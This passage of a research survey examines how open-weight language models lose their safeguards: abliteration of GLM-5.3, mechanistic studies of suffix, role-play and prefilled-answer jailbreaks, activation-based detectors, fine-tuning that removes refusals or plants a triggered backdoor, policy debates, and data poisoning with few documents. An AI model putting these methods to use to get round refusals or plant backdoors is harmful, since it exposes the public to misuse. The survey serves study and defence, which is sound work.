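In late September, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques, including abliteration, got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) gives the abliteration results: the original model scored about 90% on three tests of refusal, and the abliterated version scored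 3%, 2% and 12%. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in showing that an open competitor is unsafe. But Shi and colleagues, discussed above, also found that refusals fell steeply in a smaller version of the model. Since other simple techniques worked too, suppressing the research on refusal directions would not have made GLM-5.3 safe.

On 23 October the company released a cheaper model, based on one from DeepSeek. Wright (2026) notes in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* that researchers disclosed serious flaws in PHP, which runs most of the world's websites, that same week. The company again said that the model was for defenders. It also advertised that it keeps no record of what customers type or what the model replies. Customers can reasonably want that privacy, but without records the company would struggle to discover that someone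 had used the model in an attack.

### Who needs a model that doesn't refuse?

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) lists several legitimate uses for models whose refusals have been removed. Security testers need realistic attacks, which safety-trained models may refuse to write. Psychologists who simulate human behaviour don't want refusals mixed into their data, and researchers who audit a model for bias may get only refusals when they ask about sensitive groups. Novelists may also meet refusals when they write about violence. One of the four tools that Young compared began as a way to remove political censorship from Chinese models, a purpose that many people who favour safety training would support.

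When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many ordinary users also complained that it refused harmless questions about biology and cybersecurity.

Some of these needs can be met without a model that answers everyone. Before GLM-5.3 appeared, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can build sophisticated cyber exploits by itself. Fasano and colleagues say that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Vetted access serves large security teams well, but it does less for small firms that the developer doesn't select, and it doesn't help researchers who have to alter the weights to study how refusal works. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's capabilities can help defenders.

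### What removal costs the user

An abliterated model may lose some ability, and how much depends on the model and the tool. Young ran the four tools on 16 models of between 7 and 14 billion parameters, but only three had a full set of scores from before and after the edit. Scores fell most in school mathematics. One tool cut the score of Yi 1.5 9B from 70.9% to 52.1%, while another raised it to 72.4%, a gain within the margin of error. The first tool lowered a DeepSeek model's score by 4.5 points and left a Mistral model's almost unchanged. Young ran each edit only once, but Yi's loss of 18.8 points is too large to attribute to chance variation in the test.

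Removal was also uneven. Across eight models, one tool left between 2 and 54 refusals per 100 harmful requests. The models that still refused most also tended to change most in their responses to harmless requests, so a user could end up with a model that was damaged and still refused harmful requests. Young counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, which probably overstated how many remained. In a check of 900 replies, this method classed 72% as answers and a trained classifier classed 96%, mostly because some replies gave a disclaimer and then answered.

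An edited model's judgement can shift even on subjects where the original never refused. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared a Gemma model and a Qwen model with their abliterated versions. Each of the four models predicted whether 60 shares on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. They all received the same evidence and repeated each prediction five times, for a total of 21,600 predictions. The original models never refused the task, so any difference had to be a side effect of the edit or of how its maker had packaged the model.

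The abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. A rising market can't explain the gap, because both versions of each model received the same information and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. Both abliterated models used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. None of the four models showed any skill at picking shares.

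The experiment used a single task, in Polish, and both edited models came from one producer, whose exact procedure is not public. The shift might be a general tendency to be agreeable, unrelated to risk. The edited Gemma also came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded the first run and repeated it with the correct template. People who download such models for everyday use are unlikely to check the template.

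None of these tests showed that abliteration makes a model meaningfully more capable, and it can make one less capable. In Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3, refusal scores fell by roughly 80 to 90 points while capabilities did not change significantly. For many uncensored models, limited capability provides some protection. In the 10a Labs survey, 41% of the repositories hold models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a laptop. A model of that size may agree to plan a sophisticated attack and then plan it badly. GLM-5.3 can build a complete cyber exploit without human help, so refusal was a much larger part of what prevented its users from getting a working attack. General benchmarks give only a rough idea of where a particular model falls between these cases, because they test school mathematics and general knowledge, and an attacker does not need a model to be perfect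 at either.

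## What do studies of why jailbreaks work give each side?

Unlike abliteration, which requires a model's weights, a jailbreak requires only a way to send the model text. People wrote successful jailbreaks well before anyone could explain what they did inside a model. Early explanations focused on training. A chat model learns both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and a jailbreak can make these aims conflict. It can also use an ability that the refusal training never covered, such as reading encoded text. Interpretability researchers have since tried to find where in the computation refusal fails. Knowing this could help defenders decide what to protect and attackers decide what to target.

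### How one suffix suppressed refusal

Arditi and colleagues examined a single adversarial suffix that stops Qwen 1.8B, a small chat model, from refusing. They ran 128 harmful requests through the model three times: alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The random string was a control, since any extra text might disturb the model. They measured how closely the activation at the end of each prompt pointed along the refusal direction. This measure was high for the plain requests and stayed high with the random string, but with the suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

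The cause seemed to lie in the model's attention. A language model's attention heads carry information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to later ones. Each head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens, so more for one part of the prompt means less for the rest. Arditi and colleagues identified the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal signal. These heads normally attended to the harmful request, but when the suffix was present they attended to the suffix instead, and their contribution to the refusal signal shrank.

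In this one case, attention shifted and the signal faded together, but the experiment did not test whether shifting attention back would restore the refusal.

### Does the model still represent the harm?

When a jailbreak weakens a model's refusal signal, the model may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still represent it as harmful but not refuse. Defenders would prefer the second, because a detector could then look for the harm signal directly.

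Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for the second explanation. Chat software places each request inside a template, whose fixed tokens mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The study compared activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the template. The difference showed in the model's mistakes, when it answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. At the end of the template, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse, so harmful requests that it would answer were grouped with harmless ones. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful.

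The difference between the model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request, gives a harmfulness direction. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't distinguish the two. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* therefore describes a test in which the model answers "No" or "Certainly" when asked whether a request could cause harm. The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed that answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it unchanged.

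A reader of the authors' forum post about the paper pointed out that "No" is also a word of refusal, so the refusal direction might produce "No" however the model judges the request. The authors replied that they had designed the test so that the two directions would push towards opposite answers, and that the refusal direction may simply elicit words of refusal. The test is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that adding the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged.

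Some of the jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues studied lowered the refusal signal without reversing the harm signal. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harm signal. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites an earlier study by Zou and colleagues in which the model correctly represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks.

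Role-play jailbreaks, which surround a request with a persona and a story, show a similar pattern. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested four of them on four models. Without role-play, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With it, they refused 0% to 10.4%. The study also measured how much of the usual difference between harmful and harmless requests survived, with 1 meaning all of it and 0 none. When role-play reversed a refusal, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the answer begins. When the model still refused, the score where the answer begins was 0.26 to 0.30.

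For three of the four models, the role-play prompts also lacked a system prompt that the plain requests had, so role-play may not explain all of the drop in refusals. Gemma, which had no system prompt in either condition, showed the same internal pattern.

*HARC* (2026), which proposes training models to keep the harm and refusal signals coupled, reports that jailbreaks can suppress both signals before the model starts writing. A detector that relies on the harm signal should therefore work best against jailbreaks that don't disguise the harmful request.

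### The study of prefilled answers

In July 2026, Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined a jailbreak that does not alter the request at all. The attacker writes an agreeable opening for the model's reply, and the model continues from there. Kwon used a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from a model's activations. This one calculates

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

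where *x* is the activation. Training on labelled examples sets the vector *w* and the number *b* so that harmful requests score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. If *w* · *x* + *b* is 3, the score is 0.95; if it is −3, the score is 0.05. Like the refusal direction, *w* is a direction in activation space, but the probe only measures the activation and doesn't change it.

In four small models, refusals nearly disappeared, although the requests that the models now answered still received high harm scores:

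| Model | Refused normally | Refused with prefilled opening | Average harm score of requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98% | 5% | 0.98 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.96 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.91 |

In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, harmless requests averaged about 0.06. The same attack reduced refusals from 98% to 24% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 100% to 15% in a 14-billion-parameter Phi model.

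The table supports only a limited conclusion, because Kwon measured the harm score at the end of the request, before the prefilled words. Models of this kind process text in order, so the prefilled words could not have affected the earlier activations or changed the score. The experiment does show that these models answered requests they represented as strongly harmful, so a failure to recognise harm can't explain the jailbreak.

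The strength of the harm signal still mattered when the attack was weaker. With a less effective opening, one model refused 41 of 70 requests and answered the rest. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance.

Kwon then stopped Qwen 2.5 1.5B from attending to the prefilled words while it wrote the early part of its reply. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when the experiment blocked a similar amount of attention elsewhere. In the base model, which has no safety training to defeat, the same block cut the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. The jailbreak seems to rely mainly on a language model's ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began. A company that hosts a model can prevent much of this,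 without any interpretability research, by not letting customers write the start of a reply.

### Detectors that use the harm signal

A harm signal that survives a jailbreak can be used to detect harmful requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by comparing the model's activation for it with those for known harmful and harmless requests. It performed about as well as or better than the dedicated classifier Llama Guard 3. The largest advantage the paper highlights was on requests that use persuasion, where Latent Guard was right 75% of the time on one Qwen model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

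Detectors of this kind also need little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained probes with 12.6 million parameters on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and found them competitive with guard models more than 1,000 times larger. The probes' F1 scores, which fall with both missed cases and false alarms, were 99%, 83% and 84% on three sets of prompts.

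In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the best place to measure the refusal signal. They copied activations from a harmful request into a matching harmless one and recorded which copies made the model refuse. The effect was strongest in the middle layers just after the harmful word, and weaker by the end of the prompt. A suffix can weaken the signal at the end, but it can't change the activations of earlier words.

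Their detector, SALO, therefore examines activations across the whole prompt. They trained it without examples of the jailbreaks they later tested it on. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it caught 85.4% to 96.5% of prompts with adversarial suffixes. It also caught at least 98.8% of two other kinds of attack, prefilled answers and a type of jailbreak written in natural language. An ordinary linear probe caught as few as 32% of the natural-language jailbreaks on one model.

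These results came at a threshold that also flagged 10% of harmless prompts. Most of the prompts used to set the threshold were chosen because they sound dangerous, so the false alarm rate should be lower in normal use, but even a low rate can be a problem when jailbreaks are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and a detector catches 90% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Out of 100,000 requests, it would catch 90 of the 100 jailbreaks and flag 999 harmless requests, or about 11 false alarms for every jailbreak caught.

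Hu and colleagues also tested SALO against an attacker who knew about the detector and optimised against it. SALO still caught 84.3% of the attempts, and only 7% produced harmful answers, because the changes that hid a request from the detector often destroyed its meaning too. But the simulated attacker prioritised evasion over getting an answer, and one who balanced the two differently might do better. The detector may also miss encoded requests if the model doesn't decode their meaning.

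A probe can score well on familiar data without detecting harm. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo 1*, a research report posted on a forum, warns that a probe may be picking up differences between two sets of prompts that are separable even before the model is trained. Kwon's probe gave harmful requests from its usual source an average score of 0.97, but it gave differently worded unsafe requests from another source an average of only 0.49. Training it on several sources made it more sensitive, but false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 12% to 64%.

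All of these detectors need access to the model's activations, and anyone running a private copy can easily leave them out, as with other filters. They are therefore most useful to companies that run models on their own servers.

### One probe, used in both directions

Probes can also guide changes to a model's behaviour. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods and trained probes to predict which would succeed. They then altered the activations of five open-weight models to make a probe predict success or failure, and gave the models 100 plain harmful requests.

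The unaltered models complied with 21.0% of the requests on average. With the most effective type of probe, pushing the activations towards predicted success raised compliance to 41.0%, and pushing them towards predicted failure lowered it to 4.8%. Training the models to refuse, using the same data, lowered compliance to 11.8%. The experiment is a clear case of dual use, since the same probe can be used for attack or defense depending on which way the user pushes the activations.

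The defensive use is more valuable than the offensive one. An attacker who can alter activations while a model runs could erase the refusal direction instead, which often works better. The defensive version is useful to a company that hosts a model because it doesn't require retraining, but the company would still have to check whether the model refuses more harmless requests. Kirch and colleagues chose settings that roughly preserved scores on MMLU, but exam questions don't test whether a model has become too cautious. When Chowdhury and colleagues altered activations to counteract part of a role-play jailbreak, refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

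Kirch and colleagues' probes often failed on jailbreak methods missing from their training data. Average accuracy on these methods ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and type of probe, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers concluded that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found that a vector computed from one class of jailbreak also weakened quite different classes, which suggests a common mechanism.

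Both findings could be right if jailbreaks start in different ways but interfere with refusal at a similar point. This would also help explain why SALO coped better with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Kirch and colleagues trained their probes to recognise successful jailbreaks, which vary a great deal, while Hu and colleagues trained their detector on harmful requests, which the jailbreaks have in common.

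### Explaining a particular jailbreak

A general account of jailbreaks may not explain why a particular one succeeded. Kumar and Ahuja propose a method, LOCA, that starts with a harmful request the model refuses and a jailbreak version it answers. LOCA works with the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. At each step, it resets one feature at one token to its value in the refused version, choosing the change that should bring the model closest to refusing. It repeats this until the model refuses the jailbreak version too.

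On a Llama model, LOCA needed six changes on average to bring back the refusal, while earlier methods usually failed even after 20. The small number makes the explanation useful. Copying everything from the refused request would presumably also bring back the refusal, but it wouldn't show what had gone wrong. In the earlier layers, the most important changes were at the words of the request. In later layers, they were almost all at punctuation and template tokens, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the refusal signal forms after the request ends.

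A developer could use LOCA's explanation of a jailbreak to check whether a fix addresses the cause or only blocks the wording. An attacker gains less, because LOCA needs a jailbreak that already works.

### Did attackers need the explanation?

Interpretability has also helped people design jailbreaks. In *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) built on earlier studies of refusal, including the one by Arditi and colleagues. They reported success rates of 80% to 95% within minutes or seconds, while earlier methods took hours or failed. This is direct evidence that explaining a safeguard can make it easier to defeat.

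The explanation's value to attackers is less clear. The tests used open-weight models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters, and on one of them an older method had already reached 85%. The jailbreaks rarely worked on models other than the one they were designed for. Designing them also requires the weights, and anyone who has those can abliterate the model instead. Arditi and colleagues estimated that this would take less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model, and the edited model needs no special input for each request. The jailbreak is more useful against somebody else's product built on an open-weight model, because an attacker can study a private copy but can't edit the one inside the product.

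People without access to the weights already had many jailbreaks. The role-play prompts that Chowdhury and colleagues tested use ordinary language and require no knowledge of activations. In Kirch and colleagues' experiment, the strongest existing jailbreak for each model achieved 49.4% compliance on average, compared with 41.0% for altering activations. Attackers need only one jailbreak that works, and they can find it by trial and error.

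Defenders could have done some of this without interpretability too. Companies already screen prompts with separate classifiers, and Kwon acknowledges that a prefilled answer can't affect those either. But trial and error helps defenders less than attackers, because a list of past jailbreaks doesn't show what the next one will have in common with them. Faster attacks also help defenders, since developers need many new examples for adversarial training. For hosted models, these studies have so far helped defenders more than attackers. That could change if jailbreaks designed on open-weight models began to work reliably on closed ones, where attackers need jailbreaks because they can't edit the weights.

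## What do demonstrations of removing safety by fine-tuning show?

Fine-tuning, like abliteration, changes a model's weights, so once it removes the refusals, nobody needs a jailbreak. Fine-tuning is also very common. Businesses fine-tune chat models to suit their products, and Meta's guide to Llama 2 suggested doing so.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested how fine-tuning affects refusals in a small Llama 2 chat model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. The test used 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the study measured the share rated 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama 2, it rose from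 0.3% to 50.0%, and to about 80% with a somewhat larger set of examples.

### Why a little training is enough

Fine-tuning makes the answers in its examples more likely by reducing a quantity called the loss:

loss = −∑ log *p*(answer | request)

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to a sample answer, and the sum covers all the examples. With natural logarithms, an answer with probability 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one with probability 0.5 adds 0.7. Requests outside the sample don't appear in the sum. If none of the examples contains a refusal, the model can lose its refusals without increasing the loss, so nothing in the training preserves them.

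When the fine-tuning examples pair harmful requests with compliant answers, weakening refusal is an easy way to reduce the loss. Safety training left the model's knowledge intact, so the model only has to stop refusing. This helps explain how a few examples could undo safety training that had used thousands or even millions. It also helps explain why the models began answering kinds of harmful request that the examples didn't include. If one mechanism produces most refusals, as work on the refusal direction suggests, weakening it for a few requests weakens it for the rest.

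Qi and colleagues inferred that safety training makes only fairly superficial changes to a model. This fits Zhao and colleagues' later finding, described above, that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changes its internal signal of harm.

### Losing refusals by accident

More surprisingly, both models also became less safe when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned them on widely used public collections of harmless, everyday instructions, as a customer with no bad intentions might. With one collection, the share of worst-rated answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2. With another, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%, respectively. The researchers used the same system prompt before and after each round of training, so the prompt can't explain the increases.

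They offered two explanations without testing which was right. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. The other is that helpfulness and caution conflict, so training on data that reward only helpfulness reduces caution. Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others in both models, perhaps because the original safety training had covered those subjects less thoroughly.

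Fine-tuning can remove safeguards by accident, which affects people who would never download an uncensored model. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot to tutor schoolchildren may assume that the original safeguards are still there, and it won't find out otherwise unless it tests the finished product. However, the study measured only whether answers broke the usage policies, and didn't estimate how much harm those answers could do.

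For a closed model, the company that runs the fine-tuning service can screen the examples that customers upload. OpenAI's screening at the time flagged none of 100 openly harmful examples. GPT-4 flagged all 100 when the researchers asked it to judge them, so better screening was possible. But a second set with nothing openly harmful in it passed every filter they tried, and fine-tuning on it still removed most refusals. Testing the model after fine-tuning can also miss a backdoor. Qi and colleagues planted one in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the model gave worst-rated answers to 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests but to 63.3% of those that contained the trigger.

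The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing, which gave the company a chance to improve its screening. They released their code, but not the harmful requests in their own benchmark or the models' unedited answers, some of which contained possibly real links to malicious websites. They argued that the code gave attackers little help because ordinary fine-tuning already weakens safeguards. This argument is strong when applied to open-weight models, because anyone who fine-tuned one for an innocent purpose could have stumbled on the effect.

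### What the falling price measures

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed the refusals from a model ten times larger than the Llama 2 model in Qi and colleagues' study. The larger model was the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The original refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the altered version refused 5. Software counted the refusals, and a person also read every answer from the altered version. The altered version scored 63% on MMLU, the broad exam-style test, compared with 62% for the original. The project used one graphics processor (GPU) and cost less than $200.

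It was cheap because of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a standard method that other researchers had developed for fine-tuning in general. A layer of a network multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*:

output = *Wx* + *BAx*

Training changes only *B* and *A*. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If *B* has 1,000 rows and 2 columns, and *A* has 2 rows and 1,000 columns, training adjusts only 4,000 numbers. Engineers keep improving such methods because customers want cheaper fine-tuning, and every improvement also makes it cheaper to remove a model's refusals.

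*Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reported that, by July 2024, removing the safeguards of Llama 3 70B took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. For the 8-billion-parameter version, it took five minutes and cost less than $0.50. Volkov estimated that the same task took hundreds of hours of GPU time in 2022 and tens of hours in 2023.

The $200 and $2.50 figures cover different costs, so they don't show that the cost fell 80-fold in a year. Lermen and colleagues included the cost of generating their training data, while Volkov reused data from earlier projects and counted only GPU rental. Neither figure includes the researchers' time or skill. The altered Llama 3 kept its scores on standard tests of ability, but Volkov judged the quality of its harmful answers only by eye.

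By 2024 the price had stopped mattering much. One person can store the changes in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone else can add to their own copy of the model, so most users don't need to pay for the training. Volkov notes that a good uncensored version of Llama 3 70B, made with abliteration, was public within 20 days of the model's release. An attacker whom $200 would have deterred was probably not a serious threat, and a policymaker learns little more from the $2.50 figure than from the $200 one.

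### What policymakers heard

Congress heard about the problem shortly before the papers came out. On 13 September 2023, four senators led by Chuck Schumer hosted a closed forum on AI for technology executives and their critics. In his prepared speech, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), Zuckerberg agreed that Congress should support both innovation and safeguards. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, then challenged him about Llama 2. The center's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) confirms that he criticised the model in front of Zuckerberg.

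The details come from people who spoke to reporters. According to press coverage that month, Harris said engineers had got Llama 2 to explain how to make anthrax, and Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such instructions on YouTube. One senator remembered it as a rare moment that made people pay attention. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees*, a second-hand summary of a Politico report, gives nearly the opposite account, in which Zuckerberg found the information with a Google search, the audience laughed, and an official said it "wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be".

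Both accounts agree on the substance of Zuckerberg's reply, an argument about marginal uplift. Showing that a model will answer a dangerous question doesn't show that the answer is correct or adds anything to what a search engine would find. It is also unclear whether the demonstration involved fine-tuning, since the press coverage mentions only prompting.

A published cost figure reached the US government. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) issued a report on open-weight models, as a presidential order had required. Its *Public Safety* chapter warns that people with access to the weights can strip out safety features. As evidence, it twice cites BadLlama, a sister paper in which Lermen's group removed the safeguards of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 for less than $200.

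NTIA accepted that this was possible, but in its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter it still advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. Under the standard in its *Background* chapter, a risk from open weights counted as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed weights, from other technologies such as search engines, and from models already in circulation. The BadLlama result bears mainly on the comparison with closed models. It doesn't show that an altered Llama 2 is more useful to a criminal than a search engine, and the agency had concluded that no current model gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than open sources on the internet.

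The agency also recognised a flaw in its approach. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify restricting a model's release might arrive only after the model has been released.

The House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) describes a closed demonstration in April 2026, where a Department of Homeland Security research centre showed lawmakers from both parties models without guardrails. The centre reported that extremists were increasingly turning to such models. The notice gives no figures for this use and doesn't establish whether the models have helped anyone carry out an attack.

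### Does a number persuade without the method?

Lermen and colleagues withheld their altered weights, their training data and the exact details of their method. The weights would have let people misuse the model directly, and the rest would have let them reproduce it. The training data for the sister paper that NTIA cited also stayed private. NTIA still treated the result as established, so a government can accept that safeguards are removable on the basis of a published number, even if readers can't repeat the experiment.

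Several groups independently reached the same conclusion. Qi and colleagues found that both an open and a closed model lost their refusals after fine-tuning, and Lermen and colleagues mention that Yang and colleagues got similar results on smaller models. For a policymaker, agreement between groups that used different data is better evidence than a public recipe, which few officials would run.

A live demonstration may be more memorable than a number, and it doesn't require publication either. The 2023 forum and the 2026 House briefing were both closed sessions. The nonprofit CivAI has shown AI's dangers to staff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and to state lawmakers, according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. But outsiders can't check what a demonstration in a closed session proved, as the conflicting accounts of Harris's exchange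 with Zuckerberg show.

None of these demonstrations led directly to limits on open weights, and publishing the full method probably wouldn't have changed that. Zuckerberg and NTIA questioned how much an altered model would add to what people could already do. To address that question, researchers would have to measure what the model can do without its refusals, not just show how to remove them.

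### From demonstration to release test

Lermen and colleagues urged developers to assess the risks of fine-tuning before releasing any weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides software for this. The software removes a model's safeguards by fine-tuning or by erasing the refusal direction, then compares the result with the original. The researchers, from the nonprofit FAR.AI, found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models this way.

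The comparison rests on a simple product:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects that the model gets right. Models rarely refuse these questions because they are harmless in themselves. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The "safety gap" is the change in the product of accuracy and compliance when the safeguards are removed.

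In the Llama 3 family, accuracy in biology rose from about 55% in the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% in the 405-billion-parameter model, and removing the safeguards hardly affected it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. If each model's score is its accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate, raising compliance from 5% to 95% would increase the score by 0.55 × 0.90 ≈ 0.50 in the smallest model and 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77 in the largest. A developer who tested only the original models would see almost no difference between them, because both would score below 0.05.

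The product is a rough measure. Guessing among four choices gives 25% accuracy, so a model that knew nothing but answered every question would score 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may do worse on real dangerous requests than on the harmless questions used in their place, in which case the product overstates the danger. Fine-tuning also typically lowered the quality of answers to simple trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, a drop that didn't show up in the multiple-choice scores.

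The toolkit is itself dual-use. It includes 71 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, 51 for removing safeguards and 20 for evaluation. The paper's main text justifies the toolkit as a whole, as a way to make the safety gap easy to measure and reproduce, raise awareness of it and encourage safeguards that are harder to remove, but doesn't separately defend publishing these pairs. The researchers published no answers to the 1,111 questions about weapons and cyberattacks that measure compliance, because the answers could be dangerous.

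Shared training pairs make results easier to compare, since different data can remove safeguards to different degrees, but developers could have obtained the pairs on request, which is how Lermen and colleagues shared their benchmark. For older models, the pairs add little to the thousands of uncensored versions already online. The package's convenience matters more for new models, because it both removes safeguards and checks that the removal worked. The surge in uncensored models after November 2025 showed how much convenience can matter.

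### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tested for a more capable attacker before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first brought the larger gpt-oss model's refusal rate close to zero, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. This second step went beyond the earlier demonstrations, which had only unlocked abilities the model already had.

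They compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek open-weight model with web access.

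In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, because the original model had never refused these tasks and most failures came from general weaknesses such as using time poorly and giving up too soon. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

The study's design partly supports the conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the competing open-weight models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. But other choices could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. They acknowledge that their training data were limited and their software tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

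According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results and decided that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI was judging its own product, but the tests did examine what an attacker could turn the model into, and SecureBio ran part of them. The company published the results and a general account of the method, and kept the altered weights private. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly, but they can see and dispute OpenAI's assumptions about attackers.

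The finding applies to a model from 2025. Better general ability can remove the weaknesses that limited gpt-oss in cybersecurity, and GLM-5.3, discussed above, can build a complete exploit without human help. In September 2026, Anthropic also tested how GLM-5.3 behaves with its safeguards removed. But this time the tester was a competitor, and it published the results at least several weeks after the weights had become public, too late to affect the decision to release them.

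## Do data-poisoning studies help poisoners?

Fine-tuning away a model's safeguards requires its weights or a fine-tuning service, but data poisoning requires neither. The attacker plants text where a developer will collect it, and the developer unknowingly trains a flaw into the model. Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses text largely from the public web, so almost anyone can write something that ends up in the training data.

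Until 2025, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of a model's training data, which for a large model would mean an impractical amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size of model they tested, however much clean text the model was also trained on.

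### What the 72 models showed

The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study together. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, planting 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of clean data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times to allow for chance, which made 72 models.

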